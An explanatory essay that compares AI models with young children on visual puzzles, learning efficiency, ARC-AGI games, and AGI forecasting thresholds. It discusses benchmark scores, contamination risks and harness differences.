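In one type of spatial puzzle, an arrow points at one side of a structure made of blocks, and the solver has to choose the drawing that shows the view from there. Gemini reduced the structure to a list of column heights (4, 4, 3 and 2) and chose the drawing that matched it. The list was wrong because it left out how some parts stood behind others. Gemini still solved two thirds of these puzzles, but counting blocks was much harder for it. A person can infer that a block high in a pile must be resting on others that are out of sight. The adults made no mistakes in counting, while the best model got 20.5%.

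Chen and colleagues blame both failures on what they call a verbalization bottleneck. They think the models turn a picture into something like a description and then reason about the description. Words can capture a red car on a road well, but not the exact bend of a line.

One of their experiments fits this explanation. They trained a small model further on 1,400 similar puzzles by rewarding correct answers, a method that mainly improves reasoning in words. Its overall score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%, but its tracking score fell slightly. Another experiment gives the explanation less support. If words were the only obstacle, models that draw their answers should be better at tracing a path, but three image-generating models tested on an adapted version of the puzzles didn't solve a single maze or connect a single set of lines correctly. A model that draws its answer doesn't have to describe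 the path, but it still has to perceive the path accurately enough to draw it.

### The rise since January

Alibaba's Qwen team has published BabyVision scores for several models, with and without a code interpreter, which lets a model write and run programs while it works on a question. *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's model card for another large Chinese model, gives a BabyVision score with Python, the programming language usually used for this.

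| Model | Without tools | With code | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 49.7% | – | Chen and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.6% | – | Qwen |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28.9% | – | Qwen |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 64.7% | 70.4% | Qwen |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.7% | 85.6% | Qwen |
| Kimi K3 | – | 85.7% | Moonshot AI |

Moonshot AI also lists scores between 81.2% and 90.5% for four other models using Python. A compilation from November 2026 reports higher scores, with Qwen3.8 Max, which Alibaba (2026) launched on 3 August, at 82.0% without tools and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 95.4% with Python. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score is slightly above the adults' 94.1%, though the adults solved the puzzles by looking.

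Without tools, Qwen3.8-27B scores more than twice as high as the older Qwen3.6-27B, though both have 27 billion parameters. A change in training must therefore explain much of the improvement. The improvement also means that whatever held back January's models was not a fixed limit of systems that reason in words.

Progress has been very uneven between companies. In Qwen's comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 scores highest on programming in a terminal and lowest on BabyVision. Qwen had an interest in making a rival look weak, but its BabyVision score for Claude is close to the 14.2% that Chen and colleagues measured for the previous Claude model.

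Nearly all the later scores come from companies with a model to promote. In June the website LLM Stats listed four BabyVision results, with Kimi K2.6 first at 68.5%. The companies had supplied all four, and nobody had independently verified any of them.

### What code changes

A maze shows most clearly how a program can replace seeing. The model never has to follow the path, because it can write a program that does this:

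1. Convert the picture to black and white, so that every pixel is either wall or open space.
2. Mark the entrance 0.
3. Mark every open pixel next to it 1, every unmarked open pixel next to those 2, and so on.
4. When the numbers reach the exit, walk back from there, stepping to a lower number each time.

A program can find the shortest route through a maze, and it would work just as well on a maze of a million pixels, which no child could solve. A program can also find the odd one out in a picture by cutting it into squares and comparing them pixel by pixel.

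The model still has to recognise what kind of puzzle it faces, find the entrance and exit, and choose a suitable method. Those are real abilities, but they are closer to a programmer's than to a four-year-old's. Without tools, two of Qwen's own models, Qwen3.7-Plus and Qwen3.8-27B, are one point apart. With code they are 15 points apart, and the one that gains more is also much better at programming, scoring 42.2% against the other's 14.2% on DeepSWE, a software engineering test. The score with code therefore seems to depend heavily on skill at writing it.

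Using code only to crop a picture and enlarge a small detail departs less from how a child works, since a child can lean in to see better. A single percentage doesn't show how often a model did this and how often it used an algorithm to solve the whole puzzle.

The choice between the score with tools and the score without them depends on the forecaster's question. An employer who wants a machine to inspect circuit boards does not care whether it works by looking or by computing, and real AI products come with tools, so the score with tools matters for that use. Only the score without tools is relevant to the claim that a child's way of seeing is the hard part of intelligence.

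### Why public questions are a worry

Chen and colleagues released BabyVision's puzzles and answers so that others could repeat the tests. Companies train their models on material from the internet, so the answers may end up in the training data even if nobody intends it. The puzzle pictures also came from the web, so some models may have been trained on them, perhaps with solutions, before BabyVision existed.

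A company can also train on new puzzles of the same 22 types without using any real test questions. Training on the 1,400 extra puzzles improved a small model by fewer than five points, but a large company could collect or generate millions. It is debatable whether this is cheating, since children also get better at mazes with practice. But a high score would then show that the model had mastered 22 kinds of puzzle, and would be weaker evidence that it can see everything else a child can.

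BabyVision's many contributors include employees of Alibaba and Moonshot AI, the companies behind the top scores in the November compilation. People at both companies therefore knew exactly how the test works, though this is not evidence of wrongdoing.

Tools add a further risk, because a model with internet access could look up the answers. Qwen guarded against this on one of its coding tests by blocking commands that would download the software the model was supposed to write. Its model card describes no such precaution for BabyVision.

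A private set of new puzzles would largely settle whether models score well by memorising answers. If a model scored 82% on the public test and about the same on puzzles nobody outside the testing team had seen, memorised answers could not explain its score.

### Three children or fifteen hundred

Two other tests from 2026 also compare models with children. They differ greatly in how well they measured the children.

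*KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has ten visual tasks with 50 questions each, including counting body parts, assembling jigsaws and tracing paths. The 20 models tested were GPT-4o, GPT-5, two versions of Gemini 2.5 and 16 open models, which anyone can download. Children averaged 95.3 out of 100. GPT-5 scored highest among the models with 67.3, and no open model reached 40.

These results come from only three children, all aged six or seven. They show that some children of that age can do the tasks, but not what is typical or how widely children vary. Some tasks also depend on teaching. Children have to be taught to read a clock, so clock reading is an odd choice for a test of basic perception.

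KidVis is more useful for the mistakes it reveals. Models shown a cat with five legs often answer that it has four. They rely on the fact that cats normally have four legs instead of counting, whereas a child would probably point out the extra one. GPT-5 did worst at following lines, as did many models on BabyVision. Wang and colleagues suggest a cause unrelated to language. These models usually cut a picture into small squares before processing it, which may break a continuous line into pieces.

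*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) used far better data on children, with 309,108 answers from 1,547 children aged five to twelve in Colombia, Canada and Germany. The children did six tasks that psychologists had already checked for reliability: maths, vocabulary, understanding sentences, reasoning about what characters in a story believe and feel, completing a grid of patterns, and mental rotation. Mental rotation involves picking which of two shapes is a turned copy of a third rather than its mirror image.

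| | BabyVision | KidVis | LEVANTE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 388 visual puzzles | 500 visual puzzles | Six tasks, some visual and some verbal |
| Children | 80, on 20 questions | 3 | 1,547 |
| Ages | 3, 6, 10 and 12 | 6–7 | 5–12 |
| Strongest models tested | Gemini 3 Pro Preview, GPT-5.2 | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT 5.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash |
| What it compares | Scores | Scores | Scores, difficulty of questions, errors |

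LEVANTE-bench covered 22 models, including 19 open models from the Gemma, InternVL, Qwen, SmolVLM and TinyLLaVA families. Larger models generally did better. They were good at vocabulary, sentences and maths, and GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made no mistakes on the maths questions that the researchers kept for comparing difficulty. But every model scored close to 50% on mental rotation, which is what guessing would produce. The strongest models also struggled with the pattern grids.

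Children did not all answer the same questions, because the software chose harder or easier ones to suit each child. To compare them fairly, the researchers estimated an ability for each child and a difficulty for each question. In its simplest form, the formula is:

chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A child whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and one whose ability is a point higher has a 73% chance. The researchers also allowed for lucky guesses. They could then check whether the same questions were hard for models and children, which a total score does not show.

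The problems that were hard for children only weakly matched those that were hard for the models. Children found fractions and multiplication hard, while the models had most trouble counting objects in a picture, so a model that handles fractions may still miscount objects. In mental rotation, children found flat shapes easier than solid ones, while the opposite was true for the models.

### Comparing mistakes

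Two models can have the same score but make different mistakes. Suppose a child hears the word "lizard" and has to choose between pictures of a lizard, a snake, a cup and a shoe. Among children of a certain ability, 60% choose the lizard, 30% the snake, 5% the cup and 5% the shoe. One model answers in the same proportions. Another also chooses the lizard 60% of the time, but chooses the shoe 30% of the time and the snake only 5%. Only the first model's mistakes seem to reflect that a lizard is more like a snake than like a shoe.

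Tan and colleagues measured this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the children's and the model's proportions match exactly and grows as they differ. In the lizard example, it is 0 for the first model and about 0.45 for the second. To calculate it, they multiplied the proportion of children who chose each possible answer by the logarithm of the ratio of that proportion to the model's, then added up the results. They got a model's proportions by giving it every question at least ten times with the options in a different order.

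In maths, sentence understanding and reasoning about beliefs, the largest models made errors most like those of more able children, and the smallest models made errors most like those of less able, often younger, children. In vocabulary and the pattern grids, the results depended mainly on the particular model.

A model that guesses will resemble any child who is also guessing, so a small model's similarity to young children may only reflect guessing. On mental rotation questions, which had only two options, the models did no better than chance, and their divergence from the children was low at every level of ability. Similar errors are therefore most informative when both the model and the children do clearly better than chance but still make mistakes, since a perfect score leaves no errors to compare.

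### Tests of what infants expect

Babies cannot answer questions, so psychologists often measure how long a baby looks at something. In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung backwards like a drawbridge, with a box standing behind it. The babies looked longer when the screen appeared to swing through the hidden box than when it stopped at the box. The researchers concluded that the babies already expected hidden objects to keep existing. Others have suggested that babies simply like watching a screen move further.

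Researchers can apply the same method to machines. They show a model a possible event and an impossible one, and measure its prediction error for each, which they call its surprise.

DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, adopted this idea in its Machine Common Sense programme, announced in 2018. One part of the programme aimed to build systems that learn about objects, people and places as infants do in their first 18 months. Evaluators showed the systems possible and impossible scenes and set them problems in simulated rooms, such as finding a hidden object. Another part aimed to build systems that gain common sense by reading the web. This second approach has since advanced much further, through language models.

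The programme helped pay for the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, which Kanishk Gandhi, Gala Stojnić, Brenden Lake and Moira Dillon introduced in 2021. It consists of short cartoons in which simple shapes move around a grid, seen from above. In one, a shape repeatedly goes to the same object out of two. The objects then swap places. An observer who thinks the shape wants that object will expect it to go to the object's new place, and be surprised if it goes to the old place, where the other object now is.

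Stojnić and colleagues later showed the cartoons to eleven-month-old babies. The babies expected the shapes to pursue objects rather than places, and to take efficient routes. The neural networks in the study had learned from many similar cartoons but did not match this pattern.

In 2022, however, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reported nearly perfect results on most of the tasks. Their program had a built-in assumption that the shapes have goals and plan efficient ways to reach them, and it used Bayes' rule to infer those goals. This shows that these assumptions are enough to solve most of the tasks. But the program relied on its designers' description of the cartoon world, whereas a baby's expectations also help her deal with real people and animals.

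In 2025, Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta tested the intuitive physics of V-JEPA, a model that learns by predicting an abstract summary of the hidden parts of videos instead of every pixel. They gave it pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible, and counted it as right if its prediction error was larger for the impossible one. On a test called IntPhys, which covers, for example, whether objects still exist when hidden, V-JEPA was right 98% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models that predicted pixels, and language models that had to judge the videos in words, were much closer to chance. The result shows that a machine can learn some of an infant's physical expectations from video alone, without being taught any physics.

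V-JEPA scored only 62% on InfLevel, a harder set of filmed scenes. In June, Florian Bordes and colleagues, also at Meta, released IntPhys 2, which uses realistic scenes made with video game software. It tests whether models recognize that objects keep existing, keep their properties, move along continuous paths and block one another. People were almost always right, while most of the models tested scored about 50%. V-JEPA had evidently learned something real from its videos, but it was much less general than an infant's expectation that a ball behind a sofa is still there. Models have improved a lot since mid-2025, so the low scores on IntPhys 2 should not count as a current limit.

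### When a child's score means the same in a machine

Psychologists have spent years checking what a child's score on such puzzles predicts about the child. They studied only children, so a test with construct validity for children may lack it for machines.

Brooks's warning that performance is not competence applies to failures as well as successes, because a model may have an ability that a test doesn't show. Before choosing their instructions, Tan and colleagues tried many wordings on small models. Depending on the wording, one Qwen model scored from 28% to 57% in maths and from 48% to 84% in vocabulary. They also reduced every picture to 512 pixels square, which may have hidden details from the models.

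Making the same kinds of mistakes as a child is useful evidence that a machine solves a puzzle as a child does, but not every use requires this similarity. A household robot that never misjudged a stack of plates would be useful even though no child is so reliable. Its owner should worry about mistakes that no child makes, because experience with children would not help the owner anticipate them. A model that reports four legs on a five-legged cat may also miss the one thing in a kitchen that is out of place.

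For forecasting, it matters whether a model also does well on new versions of a test. The best way to check is to write new puzzles that require the same ability but look different, and give them to both children and models. If six-year-olds score 85% on the old puzzles and 82% on the new ones, while a model falls from 86% to 60%, the original score overstated the model's ability. Testing the children too is essential, because the model's score might have fallen only because the new puzzles were harder.

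In KiVA, a 2025 benchmark by Eunice Yiu and colleagues, the solver sees an everyday object change, for example by turning or growing, and has to identify what changed, then how it changed, and then apply the same rule to a new object. GPT-4V and the other models of the time could often identify what had changed but struggled with the later steps. Children between three and five did much better. A test with only the first question would have made the models seem far closer to the children's level than they were.

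Results without tools are the easiest check to obtain, since a company only has to turn off the code interpreter. Qwen3.8 Max's 82.0% is more relevant than Kimi K3.1 Pro's 95.4% to whether machines now see as children do. But a result without tools still doesn't prove that a model sees like a child, because its makers may have trained it on millions of mazes. A forecaster would learn more from a score on puzzles the makers had never seen, even if that score were lower.

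## Whether machines learn from as little experience as a child

A model that has practised on millions of mazes and a six-year-old who has tried twenty may solve a new maze equally well. Many people who treat matching a young child as the decisive sign of transformative AI care more about how much practice each needed than about the equal scores. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, for example, doubts that today's models have what a strong mind requires, partly because they need so many examples.

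### What a four-year-old has heard and seen

Children hear roughly 2 to 7 million words a year. The organisers of BabyLM, a contest described below, took that range from home recordings that Jill Gilkerson and colleagues published in 2017. At that rate, a child has heard 8 to 28 million words by her fourth birthday. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At three quarters of a word per token, that is about 27 trillion words, or one to three million times what the child has heard.

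Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, reached the opposite result in 2024 by counting what a child sees. He assumed that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, and that each of her two optic nerves has a million fibres carrying 10 bytes a second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 fibres × 10 bytes ≈ 10¹⁵ bytes

A large language model of the time learned from about 10¹³ tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. So the child had taken in about 50 times as much data as the model. LeCun concluded that AI will not reach human-level intelligence by training on text alone.

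The result depends heavily on the figure of 10 bytes per fibre per second. LeCun later used one byte, which is close to what neuroscientists have estimated from animal retinas. That cuts the child's total to about 10¹⁴ bytes. Qwen3's tokens, at two bytes each, come to 7 × 10¹³ bytes, so the child's lead almost disappears.

| What is counted | Child of four | Machine | Machine's total ÷ child's |
|---|---|---|---|
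| Words | 8–28 million | 27 trillion (Qwen3) | 1–3 million |
| Bytes, LeCun's first estimate | 10¹⁵, from sight | 2 × 10¹³, from text | 1/50 |
| Bytes, LeCun's later rate | 10¹⁴, from sight | 7 × 10¹³, from text (Qwen3) | about 2/3 |
| Hours of seeing | 16,000 | over 1 million, from video (V-JEPA 2) | over 60 |

Counting words leaves out what a child learns by looking, touching and trying things. For example, when her father says "cup", he is often holding one. Counting bytes treats all input as equally useful, but an hour of staring at a bedroom wall supplies 72 billion bytes at LeCun's first rate and teaches her almost nothing. Blind children learn to talk and reason well, so visual input can't be essential to either.

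The last row of the table is evidence against the idea that machines only need to watch more video. V-JEPA 2, a later version of Meta's video model, learned from more than a million hours of video and still lacks much of what a four-year-old understands. Unlike a model that only watches recordings, though, a child chooses where to look and can push a cup off a table to see what happens.

None of these counts includes evolution, which has already shaped a newborn's brain, while a model starts from random numbers. Some researchers therefore compare a model's training with evolution and childhood together. The comparison is loose because the human genome, at less than a gigabyte of data, is far too small to hold a large record of experience, though it could hold a very good way of learning.

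### Language on a child's ration of words

BabyLM, a contest that began in 2023, tests how much a machine can learn from about as many words as a child hears. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announces the fourth edition, which limits training text to 100 million words in one track and 10 million in another, and adds a track in English, Dutch and Chinese. A four-year-old may have heard 10 million words, but most twelve-year-olds have heard fewer than 100 million.

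The main test uses pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model is right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. GPT-BERT, the winner in 2024, was right about 81% of the time after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. People choose the intended sentence about 89% of the time. On a test of basic knowledge about the world, where guessing would score 50%, GPT-BERT scored only 55% with the smaller training set and 58% with the larger. So a model can learn most of English grammar from about as many words as a child hears, but it learns very little about the world from them.

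Even the grammar result makes the machines' learning look more efficient than it is. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, point out that a child hears each sentence once, whereas entrants train their models on the same text several times. The first two editions set no limit on the number of passes. The organisers argued that people can also return to their memories, but Bazin and colleagues think the organisers did not justify the comparison. Since 2025 the limit has been ten passes, so a model in the larger track can process a billion words. There is also no limit on computing power, according to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026).

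The text is also unlike what children hear. About 10% of GPT-BERT's training text was speech to children. A third came from Cosmopedia, a collection of stories and textbook passages that a large language model wrote, so GPT-BERT may have benefited indirectly from that model's far larger training. The 2025 winner of the 10-million-word track used no speech to children.

Making the training data more realistic has mostly not helped. *BabyBabelLM* (2025), which extends the idea to many languages, cites a study in which training models on speech to children did not consistently improve their grammar learning in English, French or German. Entrants have also tried presenting simple sentences before complicated ones, roughly as parents do, without consistent gains. Bazin and colleagues conclude that language models and children probably learn grammar in importantly different ways.

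Abram Demski draws a more optimistic conclusion in his debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. He used to see the need for huge amounts of data as a sign that transformative systems were further off, but he changed his mind, mainly because of BabyLM. Models had matched GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, after training repeatedly on a text with about as many words as a person hears, with only small changes in design. Demski expects AI companies to borrow these methods when they run short of text. He adds that larger models generally learn more from the same data, and compares current models to a small-brained parrot trained on the whole internet.

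BabyLM shows that companies use far more text than a model needs to learn grammar. But matching GPT-2, which often became incoherent within a few paragraphs, falls far short of learning everything a four-year-old learns. It is also unclear whether the methods would still help a model that already has trillions of words, because repeating a text ten times is useful when there is little other text to learn from.

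### Through a child's eyes

Researchers have also trained networks on what individual children saw and heard. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University used 61 hours of video from a camera that one Australian boy wore on his head between the ages of six months and two years. The video covered about 1% of his waking life. The network received still frames paired with what an adult was saying at the time. Training moved its internal summary of each frame closer to its summary of the matching words and further from its summaries of other words. If an adult often said "ball" when a ball was in view, the network gradually linked the two.

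Given a word and four pictures from the boy's recordings, the network chose the right picture 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When the pictures came from elsewhere and showed objects on plain backgrounds, it was right only 35% of the time. The experiment showed that a network with no built-in knowledge of language can learn some first words from one child's experience. But the network was much worse than a child at recognising the same kind of thing in a new setting.

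In *BabyVLM-V2*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) attempted much more. They trained a small "baby model" from scratch on data drawn from 478 hours of head-camera video from three infants aged six to 32 months. The model takes in pictures and video and answers in words. They then adapted ten tests from the NIH Baby Toolbox, which American researchers released in 2025 to assess children up to three and a half years old. In one test, a child watches a creature move behind one of two screens and, after a pause, taps the screen that hides it. The machine version uses clips of objects moving out of view.

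| | Overall | Picture vocabulary | Telling left from right | Counting objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 93.0% | 91.8% | 94.5% | 99.1% |
| GPT-5 | 87.6% | 95.0% | 96.0% | 69.1% |
| Baby model | 63.9% | 32.4% | 96.4% | 47.3% |
| GPT-4o | 74.6% | 93.7% | 89.8% | 39.0% |
| Guessing | 31.8% | 25.0% | 33.3% | 8.3% |

The baby model beat GPT-4o, which had learned from far more data, at counting. But the baby model did little better than chance at matching words to pictures, which toddlers do routinely.

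Its strong results came after training on about 113,000 practice questions of the kinds it would face, including more than 12,000 on left and right. It scored close to chance on two tests that were left out of this training. One of them involved naming how many objects are in a small group, which is very similar to the counting it had practised, whereas a toddler who can count four ducks can also count four spoons without separate teaching.

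It also generalised poorly to new footage. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt the tests with video from adults' head cameras, it scored 41.1%. They compare this with 55.2% on the infants' footage, a lower figure than the one in their main table. The training data also differed somewhat from what an infant receives. Software trained on huge collections of pictures and captions had selected the moments when the words matched the scene, leaving 138 of the 478 hours. Children have to work out for themselves which words match what they see.

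The comparison is unfair to the baby model in one respect, because the recordings it learned from cover only about 2% of the infants' waking hours. Wang and colleagues have begun a large survey of how children do on the adapted tests, which they expect to take a couple of years. Until then, nobody can say what age of child the baby model's performance matches.

### Learning a rule from a few examples

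A machine could need enormous amounts of data for its initial training and still learn new things quickly afterwards. François Chollet, then at Google, designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC-AGI-1) in 2019 to test this later learning. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

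In one task, the first grid of each pair shows green lines on a black background. In the second grid, every black area that the lines completely enclose has turned yellow, while areas with a gap in the boundary have stayed black. Most people see the rule almost at once without being told. It requires only the distinction between inside and outside, which is part of what psychologists call core knowledge, the basic understanding of objects, space, number and other agents that children have before school and mostly before speech.

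However, an ARC task can use only ideas that young children have and still combine them in ways no young child could follow. On average, adults take about 30 seconds on an ARC-AGI-1 task and five minutes on one from ARC-AGI-2, a harder version from 2025. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks scored 97% and 98%.

Machines did poorly on these tasks for years. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of them by searching through combinations of handwritten operations. Models that only predicted text scored badly even as they got larger. Scores rose sharply from late 2024, when OpenAI's o1 and o3 models began to reason at length before answering. ARC Prize reported that by the end of 2025, the best commercial model had scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2, and a system built around another model had scored 54%.

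*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the foundation that runs the tests, argues that some of this progress came from practice. A company can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. After that much practice, solving a new puzzle no longer shows that the model can learn from three examples. Google's Gemini 3 had evidently been exposed to plenty of ARC-AGI material. While working on one puzzle, it referred to colours by the code numbers that ARC-AGI uses, such as 3 for green, although its instructions mentioned neither the test nor the code.

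### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nobody explains the controls or the aim, so the player has to experiment to work out how the game behaves, guess what counts as winning and then plan how to win. Each game has several levels, and later ones combine ideas from earlier ones. The private games, which decide the official score, are deliberately different from the public ones.

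The score depends on how many actions a player needs, because an action is a unit of experience. For each level,

score = (actions a typical successful person took ÷ actions the AI took)²

An AI that takes 20 actions where the person took 10 therefore scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and the credit for beating people is capped. Thinking time does not affect the score. About 500 members of the public supplied the human results, and at least two people finished each game the foundation kept.

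When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In July, ARC Prize reported a score of about 30% for Claude Opus 5, the successor to Opus 4.6. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for OpenAI's new model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The two scores come from different harnesses, which are the programs that connect a model to the test. On the Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes between moves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories, using features that the model's maker designed. In July, OpenAI had argued for doing both in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, no leading model had got past the first level on the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six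 levels on OpenAI's.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, emphasises the gap between the two scores. The gap is a good reason not to compare Astra's 99.9% with another model's score on the Standard harness. But the adapter contains no hints about the games, and people playing them also remember their earlier thoughts, so the higher score seems at least as fair for a comparison with people. Even on the Standard harness, the best score rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in under six months.

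With the adapter and its longest reasoning setting, Astra also needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize expected machines to still need many more actions than people even when they could finish the games. That prediction failed within six months, which is evidence against the view that current models cannot learn something new from a little experience.

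It is less certain how much this result counts, because Astra had trained on a vast amount of material that may have included thousands of similar games. The foundation can keep its own games private, but it cannot see what a company trains on. People also have experience with video games, but much less. Astra's best run cost nearly $19,000, or about $340 per game, while participants received about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses.

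ARC Prize calls the result a step change but says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. It had said from the start that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games are small, and each has fixed rules and a definite way to win, whereas the real world is far more open-ended.

TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that a newer version, launched on 17 November, was the first to reach 100%. That would be almost no change from the 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, but a large one if the model did it on the Standard harness, where it has only its own notes to work with. Some systems have claimed 100% on the public games, but those claims mean little because the foundation has released a program that gets full marks on them by replaying people's moves.

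### From a pidgin to a full language

Some people want a test that is less like a game. In the 2026 online discussion of what would show that an AI was as smart as a four-year-old, one proposal was for it to turn a pidgin into a creole. A pidgin is a simplified language that adults improvise when they share no other, often for trade or work. On the traditional account, children who grow up speaking a pidgin turn it into a creole, which has a full grammar that nobody taught them.

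The clearest modern example comes from Nicaragua, where schools in the late 1970s brought together deaf children who had used only gestures at home. The children began to share signs, and younger children who joined later made the system more regular. Hearing Nicaraguans usually describe something rolling down a hill with one rolling, descending gesture. Ann Senghas and colleagues found in 2004 that the younger signers often made one sign for rolling and then another for going down. This split the event into parts they could reuse in other sentences.

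The children produced more structure than they had received, so this test appeals to people who doubt ordinary ones. But it would be very hard to score. There is no correct creole to compare with an AI's answer, and linguists still disagree about how much of a creole comes from children and how much from adults. A single child doesn't create a creole, so the test would need a community of AI systems, perhaps over several generations. Today's models have also been trained on texts about creoles and invented languages, so a model asked for a grammar could design one as a linguist would, whereas the Nicaraguan children were only trying to talk to one another.

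A smaller test might be easier. In 2005, Carla Hudson Kam and Elissa Newport taught adults and children an invented language in which a small word, similar to "the", appeared with nouns only some of the time, with no pattern. Adults tended to use the word about as often as they had heard it, while many of the children, who were about six, made up a consistent rule. Researchers could give a model the same language and see whether it also makes up a consistent rule.

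A language model could look just like a rule-making child on this test because of one setting. The model learns to reproduce the proportions in its data, so it should behave like the adults. But a user can set it to choose the most probable word every time, and if the small word appeared 60% of the time, the model would then always use it. To tell the difference, the researchers would have to check whether the model also produced new kinds of structure, and whether other learners could pick them up.

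### Whether efficient learning would be enough

A machine that learned from as little experience as a child could go on to study a million times as much language as any child hears, and Demski hopes this would remove many of the weaknesses of current models. But efficient early learning does not guarantee that a machine will reach adult ability. Robots built to learn as infants do had a long head start on language models but remained far behind them. Stefik and Price (2023), who favour this approach, acknowledged in *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs* that such systems had not fully reached the level of a two-year-old, who does not yet speak fluently. The systems also could not yet learn from books. That was three years ago, and the slow progress may reflect small budgets as much as a flaw in the idea, but it gives no support to the view that adult ability follows quickly.

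Machines can do without this efficiency wherever many people want the same thing done, because abundant data can replace it. That covers a large part of the economy. If a robot needs 10,000 two-minute demonstrations to learn a job, somebody has to spend about 333 hours showing it. A company with a thousand identical warehouses would pay for that, but a bakery with one unusual oven would have to wait for a robot that could learn from ten demonstrations, or 20 minutes.

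It works less well where the data does not exist. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models can automate work if their training covers the field well and software can check their answers exactly, and that people are not limited in this way. Astra's results weaken that argument, since it mastered games it had not seen with less trial and error than people needed. But it could try as many moves as the budget allowed, and it got a signal when it won. A scientist with a new idea may be able to run only one experiment a year, with no clear sign of whether she is making progress.

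Machines' need for trillions of words is a poor reason to think transformative AI is far off, because companies have the words and have already paid for much of the training. How well a machine learns an unfamiliar job from a few attempts is better evidence. BabyLM does not measure this, and ARC-AGI-3 measures it only in games. A more direct test would be to put the machine in a workplace its makers had never seen, give it the week of training a new employee gets, and count its mistakes in the second week.

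## Thresholds that have been proposed, and where each stands

Forecasters usually bet on thresholds that are already defined, because nobody has agreed how few mistakes a machine should make in its second week at work. Five of these thresholds are useful to compare with a child's abilities.

| Threshold | What must happen | Who decides | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Weakly general AI" | One system passes a Turing test, a common-sense test, a school maths exam and a video game test | The question's author and two experts, if there is a dispute | Still open in July, with a median forecast of August 2028 |
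| *A Definition of AGI* | An AI scores 100% across ten areas of adult ability | Anyone who does the scoring | GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025 |
| Expert panel's AGI | An AI beats 90th-percentile professionals at non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost | A majority of the panel | Median forecast of 2050, if it happens this century |
| Self-sufficient AI population | AI systems could keep running and multiplying if everyone died | Nobody in particular | Far from met |
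| 15% growth | World output exceeds 115% of its highest level in any earlier year | Economic statistics | Growth of around 3% a year |

### "Weakly general AI"

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, put this question to users of the forecasting website Metaculus. An early version of the text, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, requires a single system to do four things:

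- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, such as WinoGrande
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the SAT's mathematics section, working from images of the pages and having trained on fewer than ten SAT exams
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

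The system must also be "unified". For example, it should be able to explain its answer to an exam question or describe its progress in the game. This requirement is meant to rule out four specialised programs bundled together. A credible statement from the developers can settle the question. If people dispute it, the author and two AI experts of his choosing vote.

The Loebner Prize, a yearly chatbot contest, ended after 2019 without any program winning its silver medal. Metaculus now has no outside body to run the test, so forecasters have to imagine how it would be run. The site's administrators have interpreted it as a test in which reasonably well-informed judges try to expose the machine. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that this is the hardest of the four parts because it is the only one with an opponent. When Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran five-minute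 Turing tests in 2025, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. But the judges were students and paid online participants, and an expert with an hour would be much harder to fool.

The other parts also have problems. OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* notes that statistical patterns in text proved far more useful for solving Winograd schemas than the test's designers had expected. The SAT is easy for current models, but a company that trains on much of the internet would struggle to show that its model had seen fewer than ten SAT exams. Somebody would have to run the Atari experiment, and AI companies have little commercial reason to do so. One trader quoted on the prediction market page *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against success because of the Atari game and the rule about a unified system.

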